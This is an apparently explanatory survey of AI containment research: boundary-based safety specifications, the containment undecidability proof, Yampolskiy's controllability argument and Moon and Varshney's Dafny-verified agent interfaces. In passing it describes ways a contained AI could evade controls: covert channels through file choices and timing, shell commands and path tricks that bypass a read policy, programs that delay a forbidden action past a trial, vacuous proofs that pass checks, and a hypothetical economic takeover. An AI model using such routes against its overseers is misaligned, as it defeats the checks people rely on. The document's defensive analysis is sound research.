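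A strict limit on infiltration doesn't solve this problem. If designers allow at most 0.001 bits in any one-second step, the limit still permits a lethal signal with a chance of about 1 in 15,000 every second, which would kill the person after about four hours on average. A limit of exactly zero would rule out such an implant unless its signal was certain, but no person could meet that limit, since viruses and stray radiation get through every human boundary. Averaging over time makes the problem worse, because a single one-bit signal averages only about 0.00000003 bits per second over a year.

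Designers could handle a signal whose value is certain by using interventions, as in a causal graph. They would calculate what would happen to the person if somebody changed the signal, even if that rarely happens. The calculation would reveal the path from the transmitter to the heart, but also the path that carries a kind word.

### Decisions that keep a boundary intact

Critch's definition of an organism also requires the interior and the boundary together to make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, which comes closer to describing harm. A decision rule r gives probabilities for the next interior and actions based on the current interior, actions and perceptions. It leaves out the environment, so it can describe an organism perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The organism survives as a decision-maker for as long as r continues to describe it well.

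The two implants differ by this standard. The rule that described the person still describes them after a kind word, but not after the lethal signal, because a dead person makes no decisions.

The rule also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex's approach leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey opens its membrane by following that rule, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it, in a way that resembles consent between people.

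Critch adds a matching "situation rule", which predicts the future perceptions and environment from the present actions, perceptions and environment. The organism needs this rule to stay accurate too, which roughly means that its surroundings must stay hospitable. Destroying a person's food supply would leave their skin intact but make their surroundings uninhabitable.

These additions depend on which decision rules designers accept. Critch leaves the choice open, but a rule flexible enough to describe a decaying corpse could remain accurate after a murder. The length of a time step also matters. Light takes about seven trillionths of a second to cross two millimeters of skin, and everything else takes longer. If the model's steps are shorter than that, a bullet is always in the skin before it reaches the organs, so the state of the skin already accounts for it and the bullet doesn't count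 as direct infiltration into the interior. Critch doesn't consider this length crucial, but a specification that treated every state of the skin as a perception would classify a bullet wound as something the person perceived.

### A short list of prohibitions

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), set out a plan for using very capable AI safely. Part of it is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. It holds that people can find a set of features with three properties:

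- People can understand the features, each of which is a number calculated from a predicted course of events.
- If all of them stay near zero, existential safety is very likely, meaning that humanity probably avoids extinction or a comparable disaster.
- Technology within scientific reach can keep them at zero with high probability.

Boundary violations were davidad's main candidates for the features. In a comment on *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023), davidad called this approach "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency". The approach would give the first very capable systems a minimal morality and leave the rest of human values for later.

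The minimum is low. According to an explanation in the 2023 compilation, the plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. A tumor grows inside the Markov blanket, so a machine that removed it on its own initiative would cross the boundary it was supposed to respect. The hypothesis also concerns humanity's survival, not each person's. If a plan gave each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, eight people would die on average, and humanity would still be safe.

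#### How the prohibitions would enter a specification

The prohibitions were to become part of a mathematical check on the machine's plans:

1. Researchers build a formal model of the relevant part of the world.
2. Language models help people state their requirements in the model's formal language. Most are prohibitions on crossing Markov blankets, and a few describe the task.
3. A superintelligent system works in a box and proposes a plan for a limited task over a limited time.
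4. The plan leaves the box only if a check shows that, according to the model, it meets the requirements.

Davidad's plan keeps the boundary around the machine and adds one around people. The second boundary addresses the weakness of oracles, whose answers can do harm even when the machine is perfectly contained. Under the plan, people would use an answer only after checking its predicted effects, but the check covers only effects that the world model includes.

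#### What became of the programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the broader plan in its Safeguarded AI programme, with davidad as the first director. In March 2024 davidad noted that the programme's written plan had largely replaced the 2022 draft. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

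The programme has since changed course. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so developing specialized ones for the programme made less sense. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for the specialized systems into mathematical tools that any AI can use. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

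ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million in funding, according to its web page. Nora Ammann now directs it, and davidad has become a technical advisor. A call for teams to build and attack verified security-critical systems closed on July 1, 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann's plan does not mention Markov blankets or people's boundaries, and it includes no test of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It does keep the idea of specifying harm by comparison, for example by limiting how much more likely the system can make a harmful outcome than if it did nothing. Ammann also points out that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, which people have to examine carefully. This is easier in cybersecurity because programmers can state exactly what a program's interface should allow, whereas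 nobody has stated a person's boundary that precisely.

### People who move

A specification for protecting people would first have to locate them. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a Markov blanket can't be used to locate anything that moves in response to its surroundings.

Suppose each variable in the model describes a small region of space at one moment, and a grasshopper makes ten hops along a line, each to the left or to the right. It could end up in any of 11 places. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anyone knows their values. So to be sure of containing the grasshopper at the end, it has to enclose all 11 places, even though the grasshopper will be in only one of them.

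Drawing the blanket after watching where the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because independence concerns what an observer could still learn. An observer who knows the value of every variable has nothing left to learn, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket.

Designers could instead give the grasshopper its own variable, which follows it everywhere, but only if they already knew what counted as the grasshopper. They would then no longer need the blanket to find it.

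John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, replied that the argument applies only to blankets made of nodes in a fixed causal graph. Any variables that make the inside and outside independent form a blanket, including variables calculated from the physical state. Skin temperature is one such variable. It refers to different atoms in different places as a person walks around, but its definition stays the same.

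Demski accepted this and added a note to the title that the argument fails for non-causal blankets. In a causal graph, however, arrows show which variables are inputs and which are outputs. A blanket defined only by statistical independence may have no such arrows, and Demski saw no easy way to recover them.

The direction of the causal arrows matters for a rule about what a machine may do, because statistical dependence alone can't distinguish a machine that causes someone's illness from one that only predicts it. One commenter argued that Critch's definition avoids the whole problem because it calculates the boundary from the complete state of the world. That allows the boundary to move, but someone still has to supply the calculation that picks out a person's skin from a description of atoms.

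### Searching for boundaries in data

A program might be able to find these boundaries automatically. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a first attempt, which looks for agents in recorded data without using any information about what the variables mean. It allows a small amount of leakage, ε, because every real boundary leaks, and an agent with a perfect boundary couldn't learn anything or cooperate with anyone.

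The program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket that leaks at most ε. If a test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents that ran simple control programs in a shared environment.

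The results show how such a method could go wrong with people. The program quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight. Zarncke considers both results reasonable by the program's definition. But a machine that protected only the boundaries it found this way might treat a married couple as a single agent, and it would then not protect one spouse from an attack by the other, because the attack would take place inside the boundary.

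Zarncke acknowledges that the method does not yet work on real-world data. It needs many samples, and the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. An overlooked common cause can put a boundary in the wrong place, and people's internal states are hard to find because nobody can observe them in enough detail. Zarncke suggests that the method may suit AI systems better, since researchers can see inside them, but that would mean going back to finding the machine's boundary instead of a person's.

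Interventions might help here too. Researchers would change something and watch whether the agent adapts, as people do when they poke an insect to see if it is alive. Zarncke considers this promising but did not try it. A machine that learned people's boundaries this way would risk violating them.

### Whose model contains the boundary?

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a broader objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a paper Demski recommends. They criticize the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as systems with Markov blankets that act to minimize surprise. They point out that in statistics a blanket is a property of a model, which somebody builds because it is useful, but Friston's followers often treat it as a real boundary in the world.

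Unlike Friston, Critch holds that many organisms settle for good enough results rather than minimizing anything, and that they exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers. But Bruineberg's point still applies, since two accurate models can divide the same world differently. A pacemaker can be part of the patient's interior in one model and a device in the environment in another, even though it is under the skin. If a machine switches it off remotely, this is an intrusion from outside in the first model. In the second, one device in the environment acts on another, and the patient's surroundings then change.

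A defender can reply that a theory can be useful without picking out a single correct boundary. Doctors and tax inspectors divide up the world differently, and each division serves its purpose. In a January 2024 discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, davidad accepts that boundaries divide up a causal model rather than physical space, and explains that this model is a simplified version of a more detailed physical one.

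That answers the philosophical objection, but in practice, if the boundary depends on the model, whoever chooses the model decides what counts as a violation. The choice of model therefore belongs in the trusted base, and a machine that helped build the model could influence where the boundary falls. For example, a machine whose objective favored switching off pacemakers could propose the second model, which might predict events just as well as the first.

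### Crossings without harm, and harm without crossings

davidad also gives a more exact definition of violation. An action "pierces" a boundary if it makes a model that includes the boundary predict less accurately than the best model that lets influences cross it. The comparison is with what would have happened without the action. The definition therefore covers a lethal signal that is certain to arrive, since an ordinary model of a person doesn't predict that the heart will suddenly stop.

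A commenter tested the idea with everyday cases, and davidad answered them one by one:

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting somebody by speaking | Probably not |
| Giving somebody free food | Probably not |
| Destroying all of somebody's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably |
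| Offering a bad trade to somebody who has just seen another company's advertisement | Definitely not |
| Showing somebody the advertisement | Maybe |

Sealing people in their homes with concrete counts as a boundary violation because an ordinary model predicts that they can walk out. Speech and gifts don't count because they use channels that the model already includes. The definition does not cover starvation, so davidad would also give the machine some positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. This lengthens the list of requirements and brings back some of the questions about values that boundaries were supposed to avoid.

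One commenter on the 2023 compilation observed that surgeons intrude into patients' bodies for good reason. The compilation's writer replied that there is no conflict if the patient has agreed. In Critch's terms, the operation then follows from the patient's own decision rule. But an unconscious accident victim can't agree, so a strict prohibition would forbid the operation. The same commenter asked about killing Hitler in 1940. The writer considered allowing some violations to prevent others, but noticed that this comes close to adding up harms and benefits, which the approach was meant to avoid.

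Viruses show why it is hard to define boundaries without referring to preferences. As another commenter pointed out, a cell generally lets a virus through its membrane, much as it lets in nutrients. Unlike nutrients, the virus harms the cell. A definition that doesn't refer to what is good for the cell would have trouble distinguishing viruses from nutrients.

A machine could also do great harm without crossing anyone's boundary. It could take over the entire economy, wait until people no longer knew how to run it, and then stop all maintenance. People would die for lack of supplies, although the machine had touched no one. The compilation's writer replied that stopping would be theft if the machine had promised its support. That would require a rule about promises, and the machine might never have promised anything.

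Another commenter described an attack on a man called Steve that would change nothing inside his boundary. Someone who hates Steve could have a machine create conscious minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer without his knowledge. Designers could prohibit this attack, but a hostile superintelligence would find others they had not thought of. The 2024 post had already acknowledged that a ban on piercing would cover only part of safety.

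One critic suspected that every definition faces a dilemma. If the boundary is narrow, it is easy to describe a way to torture a person without crossing it. If it is wide enough to cover everything that matters to a person, people cross one another's boundaries all the time, and the definition needs an unstated theory of consent to separate acceptable crossings from unacceptable ones. Another participant objected that the critic had not proved this for all possible definitions. The cases support the critic, but they cover only the definitions proposed so far.

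#### Persuasion through permitted channels

davidad was most worried about advertising, calling it a weak point of the whole concept. A machine can persuade people through ordinary speech, without using any unusual channel. davidad would count stimuli as violations if they were far stronger than anything people normally encounter, but acknowledges that existing advertising is already "pretty bad". The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed people's opinions with ordinary text alone.

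A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* made the same point in computer security terms. Knowing that an attacker can enter only through the official entrance doesn't help much if the attacker can do all the damage there.

davidad suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Supervising AIs of roughly human ability would reject any action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would remove most of what makes an oracle useful, and it would fail if the machine could hide a message from its supervisors. Another option was to adopt a formal definition of deception. davidad noted that this would require a model of what people believe, and that science does not have a fully accurate one.

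The commenter proposed a more drastic defense that would confine people instead of the machine. They would live inside a sealed computation that contained only safe things, possibly until they had matured enough to take in information from outside.

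## The proof that containment is undecidable, and what it leaves open

Christiano's encrypted box and davidad's plan both rely on a check that decides what may leave the container. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such check can be right about every program, and conclude that containment is impossible in principle. Their journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), narrows the claim to "total containment". The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, made a stronger claim than either paper.

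### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. Suppose a perfect predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program, uses the predictor to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. Given its own text, Contrary runs forever if it is predicted to stop, and stops if it is predicted to run forever. The predictor is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly for every input.

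### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as deciding, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) always gives the right answer, and then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It harms humans.

The second step begins only if the first one ends, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops. We could therefore find out whether T stops by applying Harm to HaltHarm. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the function Harm can't exist.

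Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. If the conjecture is true, the program never opens the safe, but nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A perfect checker would have to settle this question and every other question that a programmer could encode this way.

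### From harm to containment

Alfonseca and colleagues next define a function called Control, which blocks R if Harm predicts harm and otherwise lets it run. They call a machine containable if some strategy does both. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can carry out any computation, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

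These assumptions don't show that any particular machine is unpredictable. For example, a program could run whatever computation people asked for, print the result, and never use the harmful operation. It would meet all three assumptions, yet a short look at its code would show that it never harms anyone in the way the proof describes.

The proof also relies on a working container. HaltHarm's first step has to be harmless whatever T is, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. So the theorem is about deciding which programs to let out, and does not show that a program can get out by itself.

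### Proofs about particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered the paper in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can predict what a particular program will do, and have proved that an entire operating system works as specified.

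Programmers can also choose a language that makes prediction easier. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that the halting problem is decidable for some languages expressive enough to write device drivers. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that real problems are not arbitrary, so even a very capable AI could be built without the ability to run arbitrary subroutines.

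CSER is right about the logic, but its proposal has become harder to carry out because AI agents now routinely write and run new programs. CSER also concedes that a complex program can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

People can sometimes settle whether particular programs stop, even though no method works for programs of every size. One of the paper's examples comes from the search for the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny programs of the same size that people believed would run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that settled whether each program of that size stops.

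### Cautious rules

An exact decider has to sort every program correctly, but a cautious rule may refuse harmless programs as long as it never admits a harmful one. For example, the Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

Pérez-Acle states exactly when a rule of this kind can succeed. Let P be the set of safe programs, O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the ones it does admit. The gatekeeper needs

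O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and a rule that always reaches a verdict can achieve this if and only if some decidable set A fits between the other two. The definition of containment that Alfonseca and colleagues use makes O equal to P, which leaves the gatekeeper no room to be cautious. If O contains only programs of a simple, recognizable form, the task may be easy.

The journal version says that approximate methods exist, but that even in the best case people would have to accept a small, positive error rate. A cautious rule can ensure that every error is a refusal of a safe program. A checker can also refuse any program it hasn't cleared within a time limit, so that it always reaches a verdict.

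A sound rule, meaning one that never approves a harmful program, also refuses some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest rule, which refuses anything that contains the forbidden operation, on every possible machine of a very simple kind. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better rules refuse fewer harmless programs, but no sound rule can approve them all. For any such rule, a programmer can write a program that searches for a proof that the rule approves it, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rule can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe and is one of the harmless programs the rule refuses.

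Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, and a trial run of 128 steps caught all of these. But a program can pass that trial by delaying the operation until step 129, and an optimizer whose objective favors escape might write such a program.

### A barrier that predicts nothing

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), consider a rule that forbids a program from writing to memory cells 0 to 511, which stand for the part of a disk that starts the computer. No checker can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will obey the rule. But a guard can enforce the rule by checking the address before each write and stopping the program if the address is below 512.

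Suppose a version of HaltHarm runs T on I and then writes to cell 5. If T never stops, the program never attempts the write, and if T does stop, the guard blocks it. The cell is safe in both cases, so protecting it doesn't require solving the halting problem.

A guard of this kind can act only on events it can observe, and it can enforce only rules that a program breaks at a definite moment. It can't enforce a rule that a program must eventually finish, because a program that is still running might finish later.

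A guard also can't enforce secrecy in general. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder with a secret file, where an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. A guard would have to compare the program's behavior with what it would have done without the file. The operators can instead change the program so that any listing of the folder leaves out the file. This removes the arrow from the file to the program in a causal graph, so nobody needs to check what the program does with the information. The method fails if information about the file reaches the program in another way, such as through the amount of free disk space.

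### Finite memory

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no new input, then after 2ᵐ steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. Running it for that long therefore shows whether it will ever stop or do harm.

At a billion steps per second, this takes about 18 minutes for 40 bits of memory, 37 years for 60 bits and 40 trillion years for 100 bits. An ordinary laptop has more than 10 billion bits.

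Cleverer analysis helps with many programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some, any checker that is always right needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 2ᵐ. Limiting programs to T steps has a similar effect. A short program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so the checker is wrong unless it takes about T steps to answer. In that time the operators could have run the program in a sandbox and blocked the forbidden operation when it came, so in the worst case a perfect checker is no faster than a container.

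### When harm depends on the world

The memory guard works because its designers can list the forbidden addresses. Nobody has such a list for harm, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm.

Let h(o, w) be 1 if output o causes harm when the world is in state w, and 0 otherwise. A barrier that examines only o can be right every time only if h(o, w) is the same for every possible w, which isn't true of most useful outputs. The same instruction, "open valve 3", is harmless if the pipe is empty and may be lethal if a worker is inside. A cautious barrier would have to block every output that could do harm in some possible state of the world, including most useful advice. A less cautious barrier would still have to predict harm, which requires a model of the world and of how people will react to the output.

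A confined machine could also output a program. It could print the text of HaltHarm without writing to any forbidden cell, and somebody could then run that program on an unguarded computer. Anyone deciding whether the program is safe to run faces the harming problem again.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents the general argument. Safety is a property of what a system does. Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A verifier must therefore either fail to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. A cautious rule rejects some safe systems, which is acceptable for small extension programs, but it might approve almost nothing when applied to a superintelligence's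 advice about unfamiliar science.

The point about the valve is a better reason for pessimism than the original theorem, because it holds even if memory is limited and the program isn't designed to defeat its checker. It applies to Airlock, which doesn't judge whether a permitted request is harmful. A design that removes the motive for harm, like BoMAI's sealed room, may make harmful outputs rarer without recognizing them, but it can't rule out accidental harm.

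### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method, including containment. The paper distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
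- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and takes the passenger to a gym because exercise would be good for them.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these provides both safety and control. Explicit control fails because of the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge. The other two trade some of one for the other. He also cites impossibility results from other fields and argues that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

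*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out, premise by premise, a later version of the argument, which compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A machine that can modify itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where guarantees about the original would not cover them.

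Critics accept that the problem is hard but not that Yampolskiy has proved it unsolvable. One commenter on *Limits to the controllability of AGI*, a summary by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, objected that the argument depends on unusual meanings of words, treats two extreme cases poorly, and dismisses everything between them without support. The "Disobey!" paradox shows that no machine can follow every order, but a machine that rejects a contradictory order need not endanger anyone.

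Linda Linsefors, who also commented on the summary, thought it gave too little space to the strongest part of the paper, the survey of results from other fields. One of these results, the Good Regulator Theorem, is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy and colleagues infer that people can't regulate a superintelligence, because they can't model one. But the memory guard regulates only where a program writes, which requires no information except the address.

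The demand for a hundred years without bugs is also too broad for a boundary, because a boundary's guarantee depends only on its trusted base. One proof from 2026 holds for any machine behind the boundary. Code stored elsewhere is a danger only if the machine can put it there.

Yampolskiy's paper also quotes people who disagree. Yudkowsky points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Christiano thinks the failure so far to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it might help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

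Yampolskiy's practical conclusion doesn't depend on such a proof. The publisher's announcement of his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, titled *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, reports his view that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. Someone could accept this and still believe that a safe design exists but that nobody has yet shown it works.

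## A verified interface: proofs about the boundary instead of the machine

The memory guard that Hamlen and colleagues described keeps a program out of 512 memory cells without predicting what the program will do. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. An agent acts through an agentic framework, the software that turns a language model's output into file reads, web requests or payments. Nobody knows how to prove much about the model, which consists of billions of learned numbers, but engineers can prove things about the framework because it is an ordinary program.

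Moon and Varshney compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop into the core by gravity when the operators lose control. The rods work no matter what went wrong. Similarly, a proof about the framework should hold regardless of the AI's goals or capabilities.

### An AI that can return anything

The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. It represents the AI as a procedure with no body, specified only as returning a value of the type Action, which lists the kinds of request the framework accepts. The proof therefore has to hold for every value of that type. Programmers call this technique havoc.

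Suppose an agent may read files only in a folder called /project. Its Action type has a single entry, Read(path), where the path can be any text of up to 100 characters. With 95 possible characters, this allows about 10¹⁹⁸ requests, too many to test. The proof needs only two cases. If the path leads into the folder, the framework opens the file, which the rule permits. If it leads anywhere else, the framework opens nothing.

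A superintelligence and a random number generator can each do no more than return one of these values, and the proof covers them all.

### How the proof works

At each step the framework is in some state s and receives an action a. It then produces an event e, such as opening a file, and moves to a new state s′. If it refuses the action, the event has no effect. The policy is a rule

Π(s, a, e, s′)

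that is true for permitted steps and false for forbidden ones. The state can include a record of earlier events, so a policy can limit totals as well as single actions. For example, it could allow payments of up to $100 each and stop the agent once it had spent $1,000.

A real framework keeps track of many details that don't matter for safety, so Moon and Varshney describe it twice. An abstract model contains only what the policy needs, which in the folder example is a list of the files read so far. A description of the implementation also includes things like the agent's place in its workflow and whether it has stopped. A refinement relation specifies which states of the two descriptions match. In this example, two states match if they contain the same list of files. The relation has to meet three conditions:

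1. The two starting states match.
2. Whenever two states match and the implementation responds to an action, the model can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state.
3. If the model's step obeys the policy, the implementation's matching step obeys it too.

The soundness theorem also assumes that the model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. Under these assumptions, the implementation obeys the policy at every step, no matter which AI chooses the actions.

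The proof is by induction and covers any sequence of actions an AI might produce. The starting states match by condition 1. If the states match after n steps, they also match after n + 1 steps by condition 2, so they match for as long as the agent runs. The model therefore has a run with the same actions as the real run. The model obeys the policy on every run and, by condition 3, so does the implementation.

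A shorter induction shows that the model itself obeys the policy. In the folder example, the list of files starts empty, so it contains no forbidden file. Each step either adds a file from the folder or leaves the list unchanged, so a forbidden file can never appear on it. Neither argument requires predicting what the AI will do, so the undecidability of harm does not affect either one.

### The PocketFlow demonstration

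Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph of nodes, and each node's output determines which one runs next. The verified interface has four actions. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, call only listed tools, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

People have usually had to write such models and proofs by hand, which takes a lot of expert work. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write them. Dafny checks every step of a proof, so it won't accept a false one, whether false by mistake or by design, unless Dafny itself has a bug. But the safety property being proved can still demand too little. A language model that sees the framework's code first may describe what the code does and call that the safety property, so the researchers hid the code from the model while it wrote the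 property.

They then applied three checks. The Dafny code had to be free of type errors. The proof also had to fail when they removed nearly all of its supporting claims, and when a language model inserted a plausible mistake. A proof that still passed after either change would have shown very little.

The demonstration covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Each ran twice, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. Every path through the workflows passed all three checks. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Writing the proofs took much longer than checking them, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

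Dafny can translate verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow uses. Moon and Varshney gave the translated program both permitted and forbidden requests, and it recorded only permitted events. These tests relied on the program's own records, so they would not have revealed an effect that bypassed those records.

#### A condition with nothing to check

One successful proof gave no protection where it was needed. The document workflow keeps a list of the documents the agent has read and another of the documents it may read. The researchers' template for safety properties included only a list of tool calls and a list of permitted tools, so it could not represent either document list.

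When the language model could see the code, it distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty. The policy required every tool call on that list to be permitted, which was true because the list was empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and it passed all three checks, although no condition covered which documents the agent read.

When the code was hidden, the model used the list of tool calls to stand for documents, so the condition had something to check. But Moon and Varshney had hidden the code to prevent a different fault, and they don't treat this result as a solution. They propose also checking that each safety condition applies to at least one situation that can arise. Without this check, the number of proofs that Dafny accepts is a poor measure of a system's safety.

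### The same agent with a command shell

Suppose the designers of the folder agent add another action, Run(command). It passes any text to a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands. They put the shell on the list of permitted tools.

| Agent's request | Folder only | Folder and shell |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in /project | Opens the file | Opens the file |
| Read /private/key.txt | Refuses | Refuses |
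| Run a command that prints /private/key.txt | No such action exists | Prints the file |

Dafny would still accept the proof. Every Read event concerns a file in the folder, and the only tool the agent used is on the list. But the command opened the private file without producing a Read event, so the rule about reading never applied to it. The proof now guarantees only that the agent either reads from the folder or runs shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's account allows.

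Inspecting the commands doesn't solve the problem. If the framework refuses any command that contains the word "private", the agent can assemble the word from pieces or start a program that does so. Deciding what an arbitrary command will do is the undecidable problem that the narrow interface avoided. The designers could permit a few fixed commands whose arguments they can check, but then the agent would no longer have a general shell. They could also run the shell in a sandbox that doesn't contain the private folder, but then the file's protection would come from the sandbox and the operating system, which the proof doesn't cover.

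Moon and Varshney accept this limit and conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's author chooses. A narrow interface seriously limits many agents. A programming agent, for example, has to run programs, and each program can have effects that the designers never listed.

### Effect exclusivity and the trusted base

The shell violates effect exclusivity, the assumption that every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the modelled interface. Dafny can't check this assumption because it concerns the installed system, not the code in the proof. The designers have to make sure that the agent can't call Python functions directly, use a network connection left open, or exploit a bug in the operating system. On a causal graph, the proof describes one route from the agent to the outside world in full detail, and effect exclusivity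 is the claim that there are no other routes.

The trusted base also includes the policy, the definitions of matching states and events, and Dafny's proof checker and compiler. A small piece of code turns the language model's text into an Action. This code can misread the text without breaking the guarantee, because the framework handles every Action safely, but it must not do anything else with the text, such as run it as a program. The AI, its training and its instructions are outside the trusted base.

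The framework runs on the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox as a second layer, but point out that engineers audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct. They cite a Linux kernel flaw that had existed for nearly a decade when it was disclosed in April 2026. Hardware isolation like Airlock's could limit the damage from such flaws.

A policy can also differ slightly from what was intended. The published theorem requires every recorded path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If that name is /project, the path /project-old/key.txt also meets the condition, although it leads to another folder. So does /project/../private/key.txt, which leads outside the folder because the two dots mean "go up one level". A link inside the folder can also point to a file outside it. The remedy for links, given in Anthropic's *How we contain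 Claude across products* (2026), is to find out where a path leads before checking whether to allow it. Any software outside the proof that does this also belongs in the trusted base.

Even when the policy is right, permitted actions can carry hidden information. An agent that may open any of 256 files conveys 8 bits with each choice to anyone who can see which files it opens. With 32 reads, it could pass on a 256-bit key. Lampson's service could leak data in much the same way, by reading files. The formal model also leaves out timing, so it doesn't cover signals the agent sends by varying how long it takes.

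If the agent may send messages, a policy can restrict their length and who receives them, but it can't require them to be true. The message "The bridge is safe" is the same action whether or not the bridge is about to collapse. Moon and Varshney leave deception and manipulation to other methods. An oracle does harm mainly through what its operator believes, and a verified interface offers little protection against that.

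### Permitted routes in working products

Anthropic describes three ways it contains its Claude models in practice. Claude's chat service runs code on Anthropic's own servers, in a container whose files last only one session. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's computer and needs access to its files, shell and network. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected and Claude's own settings.

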